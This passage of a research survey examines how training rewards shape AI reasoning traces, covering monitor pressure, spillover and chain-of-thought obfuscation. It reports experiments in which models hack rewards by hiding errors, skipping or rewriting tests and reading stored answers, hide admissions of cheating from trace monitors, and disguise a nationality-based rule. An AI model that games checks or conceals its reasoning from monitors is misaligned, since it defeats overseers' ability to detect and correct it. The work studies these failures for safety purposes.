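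In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages so that a failed installation leaves no entry. Suppose, with invented values, that a success is worth 6, a logged failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts fail. An agent that logs its errors then averages 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5, and one that hides them averages 0.

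If the rater thinks that only one empty log in ten conceals a failure and that the rest mean the agent didn't try, they value an empty log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 2.7, so training favours it. With these values, logging errors would look better only if the rater suspected that more than five in six empty logs concealed a failure.

In their example of overjustification, a successful installation normally produces no message, so a suspicious rater assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent therefore learns to produce long logs that the rater would rather not read. An answer-only grader could create similar incentives. The policy might not mention that it skipped a check, or it might pad its answer with evidence of effort.

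In this model, the problem would disappear if the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Skalse and colleagues that unlimited comparisons from such a rater determine G up to an added constant, which is enough to identify the best policy. Showing the trace to an answer-only rater brings that rater closer to seeing everything.

But a trace does not give the rater full observation, because the policy writes it. Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and leave aside cases in which an AI influences the rater by giving its own account of events. They also assume that raters correctly weigh everything they see, which real readers of traces often fail to do.

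A developer who can't show raters everything could instead account for the raters' partial view during training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings based on the installation examples. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three settings, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

This method requires knowing what raters believe about what they can't see. Small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors if the comparisons contain enough information to recover G, but sometimes they don't. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so no number of comparisons can separate the values of the two cases. Training could then favour hiding errors even with a perfect model of the rater.

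### The Thinking Reward Model

Some researchers build reward models specifically to score reasoning. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Thinking Reward Model, which gives each trace a single score. They trained it on about 103,000 pairs of traces, all of which led to correct final answers.

They excluded wrong answers for two reasons. First, a separate checker can tell whether an answer is right, so the reward model could focus on how well the policy reasoned. Second, wrong answers confused the AI judge that made the labels. The judge might have to choose between a mostly sound trace with one small slip that made the answer wrong and a trace that reached the right answer through an invalid shortcut. In such cases, the correctness of the answer could outweigh the quality of the reasoning.

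To make the labels, DeepSeek-V3.2 first mapped each trace as a graph showing which steps depended on which earlier ones. It then compared pairs of traces on whether the overall structure was efficient and coherent and whether the individual steps were concise and valid. It compared each pair three times in each order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a consistent winner.

They checked the labels on a sample of 400 pairs, with these results:

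| Evaluator | Agreement with the labels, ties excluded |
|---|---|
| Three human experts | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.3% |

This is much higher than the 71–72% agreement between experts on research reports, but the tests aren't comparable, because Zhang and colleagues had already removed pairs on which the judge was inconsistent, and the percentages leave out pairs that the evaluators called ties. The check shows that the labels don't just reflect one model's quirks, but it can't establish that the four criteria identify the reasoning that actually produced the answer.

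The reward model was useful for choosing among outputs. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B was right 44.7% of the time with a single attempt and 64.0% when the reward model picked the best of 16 traces. Larger models gained about seven percentage points on the 2025 competition. The Thinking Reward Model's picks were generally as good as or better than those of two existing reward models, but the comparison didn't include a simple majority vote among the 16 answers.

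Zhang and colleagues also used the scores in reinforcement learning, with this reward:

reward = v × (1 − α + α × σ(t))

Here v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the trace's score, and α sets how much the trace counts. With their choice of α = 0.2, a wrong answer always earns 0, however polished its trace, and a right one earns between 0.8 and 1. Similarly, Posterior GRPO, a method for training models to write code, rewards good reasoning only when the final program is correct, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

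Even with the safeguard, a policy that hasn't reached the optimum could gain reward by trading some accuracy for better-looking traces. A policy that is always right but writes traces with the lowest possible scores averages a reward of 0.8, while one that is right 85% of the time and writes traces with the highest possible scores averages 0.85. This is true even though Zhang and colleagues prove that their reward keeps the same optimal policies as rewarding correctness alone.

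The trace reward improved accuracy. With it, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 31.8% on science and general reasoning tests, compared with 27.9% when the reward depended only on the answer. The two Qwen models gained 2.0 to 3.2 points on science and mathematics. However, the gains depended on the weight α. At α = 0.8, the larger Qwen model did about as well as with no trace reward, averaging 28.1% on science and 43.8% on mathematics, compared with 27.9% and 44.0%.

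Zhang and colleagues also report that the trained policies reasoned better, but DeepSeek-V3.2 both made the labels and judged the reasoning, so the policies may have learned to match its preferences. The experiments didn't test whether the traces still showed what drove the answers. This matters because *CRoS* (2026) found that some other rewards on trace content made traces shorter or less informative.

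### Scoring traces with labels from answers

The next method rewards traces using labels based only on answers. In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4o read each pair and inferred a checklist, usually of five considerations that the preferred answer had addressed and the rejected one had missed. During training, another model scored the policy's traces against the checklist.

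A good trace often comes with a good answer, so adding the checklist score directly would partly reward the same thing twice. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running estimate of how large the checklist score usually is in relation to the answer's score. They reward only the excess:

trace bonus = 0.05 × max(0, checklist score − usual ratio × answer score)

For example, with a checklist score of 0.5, an answer score of 0.6 and a usual ratio of 0.5, the excess is 0.2 and the bonus is 0.01.

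On three sets of questions, policies trained with this bonus won more often than they lost against policies trained without it, by 7.67 to 10.92 percentage points across five small models. For two of the five, the 95% confidence interval included zero. The bonus worked better than the raw checklist score for all five. In a test on one model, question-specific checklists also did better than a single general checklist or an overall score for the trace.

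All the win rates came from AI judges, so the study doesn't show whether people would prefer the new answers. It also doesn't show whether the policies were thinking about the checklist items or just mentioning them. The original pairs contained no traces, so GPT-4o had to guess what good thinking would have covered from the finished answers. During training, one model's overall outputs grew longer with the bonus, while its final answers on a separate test stayed about the same length. In one of the paper's examples, the trace from the model trained with the bonus includes a plan to make the answer comprehensive. A judge could give credit for completeness based on that plan, even though the model had not yet written the answer.

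Labels based on answers cause more obvious trouble when a trace and its answer conflict. In *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of paired responses to questions about videos. Each response included long reasoning, and the response with the correct final answer counted as better. If the reasoning supports one option but the response names another, this rule can rank bad reasoning with an answer that is correct by luck above good reasoning with a mistaken final answer.

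Three annotators therefore reviewed the responses, and the researchers dropped any pair that an annotator questioned. This cut the benchmark by 14%, from 2,450 pairs to 2,100. An AI model did the same check on the 35,000 video pairs in the training data. The researchers also removed pairs whose responses differed too much in length, so that a reward model couldn't succeed just by preferring longer ones.

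Their best reward model, VideoDRM, picked the correct response in 63.8% of the benchmark pairs, compared with 52.4% for the model it was built from and 62.9% for GPT-5.2. The scoring exaggerates these gaps. VideoDRM scored each response separately, while the other two compared each pair eight times and had to choose correctly at least five times. Random guessing would have scored about 36% under their method and 50% under VideoDRM's.

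VideoDRM also helped choose among a model's answers. On questions where the model's eight attempts included both right and wrong answers, VideoDRM picked a right one 63.5% of the time, compared with 44.7% without selection. Wei and colleagues tested how the mix of video and image data affected their reward models, but they didn't train a version on the conflicting pairs or one that saw only the final answers. Their results therefore can't show how much the filter helped, or whether reading the reasoning made the reward model more accurate.

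## How is hidden reasoning trained when the grader sees only the answer?

When an answer earns a high score, most training methods make the whole output more likely, including the reasoning trace that came before the answer. The grader's scores can therefore shape the trace even when the grader sees only the answer.

### Thought Preference Optimization

An early and simple version of this design is the method in *Thinking LLMs*, an October 2024 paper, which calls it Thought Preference Optimization. It starts with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model that normally answers directly, and repeats three steps:

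1. The model writes eight outputs for each instruction, with fixed keywords that let a program find where the response begins.
2. The program strips out the thoughts, and the judge scores the responses. The researchers can subtract a penalty for length.
3. The model trains on the best and worst full outputs, thoughts included, with DPO, which makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

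The researchers had practical reasons for hiding the thoughts from the grader. They knew of no judge that could evaluate thoughts, and building one would have required examples of human thinking, which are hard to collect and might not suit a language model. They also wanted better responses, so they preferred to reward those directly. Their reasons did not include keeping the thoughts honest enough to monitor, which OpenAI had emphasised a month earlier.

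The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, a chat test scored by an AI judge, for this method and the same model trained the same way without thoughts.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 24.9% | 37.6% | 41.1% | 45.2% | 48.4% |
| Thoughts first | 16.4% | 31.0% | 44.9% | 52.5% | 50.8% |

At first, asking for thoughts made the responses worse. By the second round, the thinking model was ahead, although nobody had graded its thoughts. The paper's main comparison, 52.5% against 48.4%, uses each model's best round. After four rounds each, the thinking model led by 2.4 points.

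Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used a similar design with reinforcement learning and a reward model that read only the prompt and the response. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 58.7 on AlpacaEval 2 when trained to think before responding and 45.6 when given the same training without thinking. On a general knowledge test, however, the thinking model scored slightly lower, at 70.0 compared with 71.7.

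### How the reward reaches the trace

Let π(c | x) be the probability that the policy writes trace c after prompt x, and π(y | x, c) the probability that it then gives answer y. An answer-only reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the answer. Training tries to increase J, the average reward over everything the policy writes. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights:

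∇J = E[r(x, y) × (∇log π(c | x) + ∇log π(y | x, c))]

E is the average over the policy's outputs. The term ∇log π(c | x) is the change in the weights that makes the trace c more likely, and ∇log π(y | x, c) is the change that makes the answer y more likely after that trace. The reward multiplies both terms, even though it doesn't depend on c.

The same trace can lead to different answers, so what matters for the trace is their average reward:

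R(x, c) = Σ π(y | x, c) × r(x, y), summed over all answers y

Training makes traces with a high R more likely. In practice, developers first subtract a typical reward for the prompt, so traces that lead to below-average answers become less likely.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the trace as a latent variable, an intermediate quantity meant to make the right answer more probable. Korbak and colleagues compare traces with activations, which training also shapes only through their contribution to the final answer. Both can therefore contain things the developer penalises in answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

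This kind of training can improve reasoning that the grader never checks. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of this for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples a group of outputs for each prompt. GRPO gives each output an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation s of the group's rewards. Suppose a share p of the traces are sound, and that sound traces reach the right answer with probability α and faulty ones with probability β. In a large group, the average advantages are:

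sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β) / s

faulty traces: −p(α − β) / s

If a quarter of the traces are sound, and α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, then the average advantage is 1.31 for sound traces and −0.44 for faulty ones, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

However, this result holds only on average. A faulty trace that reaches "14 days" by luck has an advantage of 1.53, the same as a sound trace with that answer. The proof also assumes that α is greater than β, which is false if a coding agent passes the grader more often by deleting tests than by fixing the code. In that case, the same formulas give deletion the higher average advantage.

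Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after answer-only training, counting an attempt as a success only when both the reasoning and the answer were right. The trained model did better at every number of attempts they tested, up to 1,024. An AI judge checked the reasoning, so any mistakes it made affect the result. In a 2022 experiment cited in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), people checked the reasoning instead. Supervising only the answers to school math problems led to about as many wrong answers as supervising the steps too, but more right answers reached through wrong steps.

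### Direct pressure

A trace-reading grader gives a reward r(x, c, y) that may depend on the trace as well as the answer. It splits into two parts:

r(x, c, y) = r̄(x, y) + d(x, c, y)

The first part, r̄(x, y), is the average reward for answer y to prompt x across the traces that the policy currently writes before that answer. The second part, d(x, c, y), is direct pressure, the amount by which the particular trace c raises or lowers the reward from that average.

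Suppose a grader gives the answer "14 days" a score of 1.0 after a tidy trace and 0.6 after an untidy one, and half the traces that reach this answer are tidy. Then r̄ is 0.8, and d is +0.2 for tidy traces and −0.2 for untidy ones. The policy can increase its reward by 0.4 by tidying an untidy trace without changing the answer. With an answer-only reward, d is always zero, so the policy can increase its reward only by writing traces that lead to better answers.

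Even then, the reward can reflect opinions about traces if it comes from a reward model whose labellers saw them.

### Spillover

A developer can also change the trace by penalising something in the answer. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a research note from 2025, tested this with the small model Qwen3-4B. Training rewarded the model for solving puzzles and penalised it for certain statements in its visible text.

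In one puzzle, the model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector. When the researchers penalised the word "detector" in the answer, it also became rarer in the trace, and in some runs it disappeared.

In another setup, the model could run commands on a computer containing the program that checked its answers. The researchers altered the stored answers to a grid puzzle so that an honest solution always failed. To pass, the model had to read the stored answer or rewrite the checker. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the visible text, the phrase almost vanished from the trace as well. The model still read the answer from a variable called GROUND_TRUTH and passed about as often as before.

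A model that stops using one phrase can still describe the same act in other words. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1-mini penalise any mention of reading the checker's code. It was given only the model's short explanation of each command, not the command or the trace. The model then mentioned reading the code less in both its explanations and its traces, and it often read the code and wrote in the same turn that it couldn't. This penalty did lower the pass rate, by 11 percentage points, although a run four times as long recovered some of the loss.

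These are toy tasks, and the model is small. But the effect appeared with the first banned words the researchers tried. With the AI judge, they tried several grading prompts before the penalty worked as intended.

They propose two causes. One is that the same weights write the trace and the answer, so a model that learns to avoid a subject in its answers may also avoid it in its traces. The other is that the policy gradient uses the answer's reward to update the trace as well. Suppose the answer mentions cheating 60% of the time when the trace does and 20% of the time when it doesn't, and mentioning it in the answer lowers the reward by one point. Mentioning cheating in the trace then lowers the reward by 0.4 points on average, so training discourages it.

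Using different models for the trace and the answer removes the first cause but not the second. When the researchers tried this, the word "detector" sometimes stayed in the trace, but the results varied widely between runs. They regard the remaining spillover as some evidence for the second cause.

A possible remedy for the second cause is to separate the reward for the task from the penalty, and apply the penalty only to the answer:

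update = task reward × (∇log π(c | x) + ∇log π(y | x, c)) − penalty × ∇log π(y | x, c)

The trace is then rewarded for helping to solve the task and is not penalized when the answer says something forbidden. If one model writes both parts, penalizing the answer could still affect the trace through their shared weights, so a developer might need both remedies. The original experiments tested only the separate models.

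Even with spillover, traces and answers can differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave hints to open-weight reasoning models and compared their traces with their answers. The models acknowledged the hint only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, and only in the answer in 0.5%. This shows that traces can contain a lot that models leave out of their answers, but not how much training had already removed from the traces.

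Shared weights can also bring the style of a trace into the answer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without thinking first. They switched thinking off and rewarded right answers to mathematics problems. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers also grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and the average number of expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13.

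Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model was reusing its existing thinking mode. They identified a small part of its activations that distinguished thinking mode from non-thinking mode. Restoring the original model's values there removed 75% of the improvement. When they amplified the changes that training had made to the weights, the model began to write the marker that closes a block of thinking, although no block was open. Its accuracy reached 72%, just below the original model's 74% with thinking on.

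In this setting, the model has moved its reasoning into the answer, so an answer-only grader still sees a lot of it. If the grader prefers a certain style of reasoning, that preference directly affects the reward.

### Reasoning that outlives its use

The policy gradient rewards everything in a trace that leads to a good answer, including steps that contributed nothing. If a model often writes "let me double-check" without checking anything, and the phrase happens to appear in many early successes, training makes it more common. If answers later turn out equally well with and without the phrase, R(x, c) is the same in both cases, so on average training neither encourages the phrase nor removes it.

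In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) analyse when an agent should learn to think, given that thoughts earn no reward and don't change the outside world. They prove that a standard training step selects a thought only if the current policy performs better after it. The policy must therefore already contain some better behaviour that the thought can trigger.

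In their example, an agent on a line of ten positions walks away from its goal in one "thought state" and towards it in another. It first learns to switch to the better state before walking. With more training, it learns to walk straight to the goal without thinking. It stops thinking because rewards in this model shrink with every step of delay.

A reward for correctness alone doesn't penalize useless reasoning, so it can remain in the trace. Penalizing long traces would discourage it, but would also be direct pressure, because the reward would then depend on the trace. Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty could make a model skip important steps.

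In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace. They cut off the trace after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer at that point with the probability after the full trace. If the two are nearly equal from the start, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason.

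Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. The importance of the trace fell on 19 of them and ended near zero on 18. Where traces mattered least, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well or better. On one matrix task, accuracy could rise while the traces shrank to vague plans. Traces reliably became more important only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. These models had no earlier training as reasoning models, and harder problems might leave less room for reasoning that doesn't affect the answer.

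A trace can also influence an answer without being necessary for it. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Qwen2.5-7B assessed loan applications and earned reward for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. After training, it followed this rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases but never gave nationality as a reason. When one applicant's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, the trace described the shortfall as a minor concern if he was Canadian and a sign of financial strain if he was American.

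The researchers then took 1,200 outputs whose traces didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt and left the trace unchanged. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so the model was mostly following its trace. Yet in a later test, when the model had to answer without a trace, it made mostly the same decisions. It seems to have learned to let nationality affect its decisions both through a slanted argument in the trace and directly, without any argument.

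The researchers also tried rules based on other attributes, such as age and income. Traces that openly used the attribute usually became more common if they had tended to come with right answers before training, and rarer if they had tended to come with wrong ones. The policy gradient predicts this pattern, although the changes were small.

### Learning from transcripts

Developers also train models by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. For an example with trace c and answer y, the penalty is:

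−log π(c | x) − log π(y | x, c)

This formula doesn't include a grade. If the trace has 2,000 tokens and the answer has 100, about 95% of the text the model learns to imitate is trace, whether or not anyone read it. A developer can leave the trace out of the penalty, but then the examples no longer teach the model how to reason.

Graders have an earlier role, which is deciding which transcripts to keep for training. Suppose the model admits that it guessed in 20 of 100 transcripts, and a filter that reads the traces drops only 15 of those 20. Admissions then appear in 5 of the remaining 85 transcripts, so their share falls from 20% to about 6%, and a model trained on these transcripts learns to admit guessing less often. If the transcripts come from the model itself, training on the ones that pass the filter will initially push its weights in the same direction as a reward of 1 for passing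 and 0 for failing. The filter therefore puts direct pressure on the trace, even if the developer doesn't think of it as a reward.

An answer-only filter avoids this but lets through whatever the traces contain. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, GPT-4o-mini wrote code for problems that each came with one incorrect test. The researchers told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases to match wrong results, and it did so 28% of the time. They then kept only the honest solutions, removed the instruction from the prompts and trained GPT-4o-mini on the resulting 146 examples. The trained model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind.

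In half of the traces in the training data, the model mentioned the tests, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass them. In one trace, the model noticed that a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered a workaround, and then wrote a correct function. The answer was honest, but training on the trace taught the model to consider cheating.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same examples. But every model cheated more than it did when it was trained with the instruction left in the prompts. The traces are probably the cause, but the researchers didn't confirm this by training a model on the answers alone.

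Later reinforcement learning may not correct the invalid traces a model has learned to imitate. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), answer-only reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of models fine-tuned on traces from other problems, but very few of their traces became valid. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), some models trained on correct traces wrote fewer valid ones after reinforcement learning, even as their accuracy rose. Irrelevant traces do reduce accuracy on harder problems, however. In the grade-school math experiments of *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, the accuracy of a model trained on irrelevant traces dropped sharply compared with that of models trained on correct ones as the number of operations grew.

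Good reasoning habits can also persist through training. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, how much the traces mattered on a task at the start correlated with how much they mattered at the end (correlation 0.40). The correlation was 0.62 for a measure of how clearly the trace alone pointed to an answer. Fine-tuning first on a small set of good traces raised both measures, and they rose further during reinforcement learning.

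The traces a model is trained to copy may be simulated. Google doesn't release the raw traces of its Gemini models, so Bhaskar and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to write simulated thoughts before its responses. They then fine-tuned their models on this text, which gave the models their starting habits.

Omissions could pass from model to model in the same way. If spillover has taught one model not to mention a shortcut, its transcripts contain examples of taking the shortcut without mentioning it. A later model trained on those transcripts could learn to omit it too, even if its own developer never penalises mentioning the shortcut and never shows a trace to a grader.

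## What happens to the trace when its contents earn reward?

If a model loses reward for admitting in its trace that it cheated, but still earns reward for cheating, training can remove the admissions and leave much of the cheating. A grader that reads the trace then gets little more information than one that sees only the answer. Rewarding the trace does less damage when that reward favors the same behavior as the task reward, and some newer methods reward traces for being informative.

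### Training against a monitor

OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports the founding experiment. A reasoning model learned to pass coding tasks without doing the work, either by ending the program before all the tests had run or by making the tests skip themselves. The model was soon using both cheats in nearly every training environment.

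The researchers used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for cheating. One monitor saw only the agent's actions and outputs, while another also saw its traces. A simple text search could find both cheats afterwards, so the researchers could count how many instances each monitor had caught.

| Monitor sees | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
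| Actions, outputs and traces | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The monitor with traces caught more cheating and was only slightly less precise. Of the cases it flagged, 77% contained one of the two cheats, compared with 81% for the monitor without traces. Some of the other flags may also have been correct, since the monitors checked for any kind of cheating.

Baker and colleagues then tried penalising whatever the monitor flagged. They used a less capable model, which could edit the tests even though its instructions forbade it. They counted an output as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed once they restored the original ones.

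When the model earned reward just for passing the tests, it cheated more and more often. Its traces openly described the cheating, and halfway through training, a monitor that read only the traces caught almost every case.

The researchers then trained another copy of the model, rewarding it only if it passed the tests and the monitor flagged nothing. The penalised model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the unpenalised one. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. Without the original tests to compare against, a developer would have seen a better model and almost no flagged traces.

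Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor to discard outputs, giving each model up to 32 attempts to produce one that passed. Midway through training, the unpenalised model often failed all 32 times, so a developer would at least know that something was wrong. The penalised model always produced an output that passed within the 32 attempts.

These cheats were simple, and the researchers note that the monitor missed them only because it couldn't see the model's actions. They still suggest that developers may need to avoid strongly optimizing the trace and accept a somewhat weaker or more expensive model as a result. They call this trade-off a "monitorability tax".

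### What a clean trace is worth

An invented example shows what the loss of admissions does to labels. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 outputs. Its traces admit the cheating in 60% of those cases, and wrongly suggest cheating in 1% of the honest ones. Call a trace clean if it contains no sign of cheating. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an output with a clean trace is a cheat is:

P(cheating | clean trace) = (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 4%

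Now suppose training cuts the admissions to 3% and changes nothing else.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating outputs with an admission | 60 | 3 |
| Honest outputs that look like cheating | 9 | 9 |
| Outputs with clean traces | 931 | 988 |
| Cheating outputs among these | 40 (4.3%) | 97 (9.8%) |

Without seeing the trace, the grader would put the chance of cheating at 10%. A clean trace used to lower this estimate to about 4%, but now barely changes it. The trace's contribution, measured by the conditional mutual information discussed earlier, falls from 0.19 bits to less than 0.002.

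A grader that accepts every output with a clean trace now wrongly accepts 97 cheating outputs instead of 40. Its flags are also much less reliable, since only 3 of the 12 flagged outputs are cheating. Before training, rejecting flagged outputs made the grader right 95.1% of the time, compared with 90% for accepting everything. After training, it is right only 89.4% of the time, so it would do better to ignore the traces and accept everything.

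Meanwhile, the number of flags has dropped from 69 to 12, which a developer could easily mistake for progress. Even if the model did cheat less, in 8% of cases instead of 10%, the chance that it had cheated despite a clean trace would still be about 8%, nearly twice the original figure.

### When the reward on the trace conflicts with the task

Whether penalising admissions of cheating does harm depends largely on whether cheating earns more reward than honest work. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 40% of the time and cheating always passes. The table gives the average reward for each behaviour under three invented schemes.

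| Behaviour | Pass the tests | Pass the tests with a clean trace | Pass tests that can't be fooled, with a clean trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheating and admitting it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheating without admitting it | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When cheating can pass the tests and the trace must look clean, a model earns the most reward by cheating without admitting it. A model gains nothing by cheating if the tests are sound, so it has no reason to hide it. Yan and Hewitt's paper on misspecified rewards, discussed below, cites research by Kaufmann and colleagues that found traces became less revealing when the reward on the trace conflicted with the reward on the output.

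Rewarding a trace should do little harm if the reward goes only to reasoning that leads to a truly correct answer. Zhang and colleagues' reward and Posterior GRPO both follow this rule. But this protection depends on how reliably the answer is checked. If a program can pass the check by cheating, a polished trace for it earns the same bonus as one for an honest solution.

Rewards on the trace that are unrelated to cheating can also remove information. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly about science questions. The median trace shrank from 886 tokens to 256, while accuracy stayed at about 45%. An AI judge found the short traces just as readable, but its score for how much of the necessary reasoning they contained fell from 0.89 to 0.74 out of 1. This loss was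 much smaller than the one in OpenAI's experiment.

A developer may also put pressure on the trace unintentionally. Many training methods include a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The traces failed to match the outputs only in the run with the penalty. Two runs are too few to settle why, but one possible explanation is that the original model would rarely have written about cheating, so the penalty discouraged the model from admitting to it.

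Keeping the trace out of the reward doesn't solve the problem if the reward for the answer is wrong. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on tasks where the reward contradicted the prompt:

- The prompt set a word limit, but the model earned reward for exceeding it.
- The prompt asked the model to score two responses that people liked equally, but the reward favoured Gemini's response over Claude's.
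- The prompt asked for correct code, but the reward went to code that passed some of the tests and failed others.

By the end of training, the models did what the reward favoured in at least 93% of cases on the first two tasks and 59% on the third. A monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of these cases on average, and almost none on the scoring task, even though no reward had depended on the traces. Reading an AI judge's reasoning may therefore fail to reveal its bias.

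Yan and Hewitt explain that the models mostly reasoned about what the prompt asked for, and the prompt never mentioned the reward. A stronger monitor didn't help on the scoring task, because the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. Anwar and colleagues also saw monitors become less accurate on two tasks where the checkers were flawed and the trace earned no reward. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* attributes similar losses to spillover.

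### How much pressure does it take?

Nobody has established how much reward pressure on the trace is safe. In several experiments, the early results looked good. For example, when OpenAI used its monitor to discard outputs as well as to apply penalties, the penalised model initially produced more honest solutions than the unpenalised one and cheated no more often. But about a quarter of the way through training, the share of tasks on which its accepted output was a cheat began to rise quickly.

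Anwar and colleagues saw the same pattern when they rewarded a small model for passing two visible tests and for getting past a monitor. The model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then resumed cheating in ways the monitor missed.

*Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs* (2026) tracked a vision-language model through 200 steps of safety training. A score for how useful its traces were to a monitor rose from 0.648 to 0.685 around step 80, then fell to 0.394, while the reward rose overall from 0.617 to 0.852. Spillover could also cause such a decline, so this isn't clear evidence about direct pressure. But a developer who stopped any of these three tests early might have concluded that the reward was safe.

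The step counts don't give a threshold that applies to other models, because the experiments used different tasks, batch sizes and reward strengths. A frontier training run may also combine very weak pressure with an enormous number of outputs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) discusses this problem in response to OpenAI's account of accidentally grading traces.

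Redwood Research assumes that the effect of weak pressure on the trace grows in proportion to the amount of training. Under this assumption, if the trace influences the reward one ten-thousandth as much as it would in a deliberate experiment, training on 100 million outputs would change the traces about as much as training on 10,000 outputs in that experiment. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but says that the teams running frontier training probably know much more.

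Some parts of a trace may also change faster than others. Redwood Research accepts OpenAI's experiments with deliberate pressure on traces as good evidence that the accidental pressure was too weak to change properties such as how confident a trace sounds. Redwood is less reassured that rare statements were unaffected. If a model mentions a harmful goal in one trace in 1,000, and the grader lowers the score only for those traces, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without any visible change in a general test of monitorability.

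Hard tasks might offer some protection. Baker and colleagues suggest that a model may struggle to carry out complex cheats without writing out its reasoning, although they expect this difficulty to shrink as models improve. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) dispute that needing the trace is enough to make monitoring reliable. They distinguish four levels of how necessary a trace is to the answer and use hard prediction tasks to demonstrate monitoring failures at the three lowest.

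Anwar and colleagues prove that if a model needs its trace to reach the answer, the trace must contain information about the answer, but not necessarily the information a monitor wants. For example, a coding agent might need a long trace to work out a repair, but the trace might not show whether the agent also changed a test.

### Rewarding traces for being informative

Anwar and colleagues therefore asked whether training could protect the trace. They reward a trace for making its own answer easier to predict. For each prompt x, the model writes n traces and answers. The reward for trace cᵢ, which led to answer yᵢ, is:

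rᵢ = [log π(yᵢ | x, cᵢ) − log((1/n) Σ π(yᵢ | x, cₖ))] / length of yᵢ

The sum covers all n traces for the prompt. Suppose there are four, and the model would give a particular answer with probability 0.8 after that answer's own trace and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so before dividing by length the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3) ≈ 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because the trace would give no information about the answer.

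This is still direct pressure, since the reward depends on the trace. But it needs no labels for good or bad behaviour, and it doesn't use a monitor's verdict, so it doesn't teach the model what a monitor will miss.

In their first tests, Anwar and colleagues added this reward while still rewarding models for getting past a monitor. On the coding task, the model stopped cheating and didn't start again. On hard mathematics problems with a checker that accepted any negative number, cheating never took hold. The method worked less well when the model had to translate mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean and the checker tested only whether the result compiled. In that task, cheating became less common but continued.

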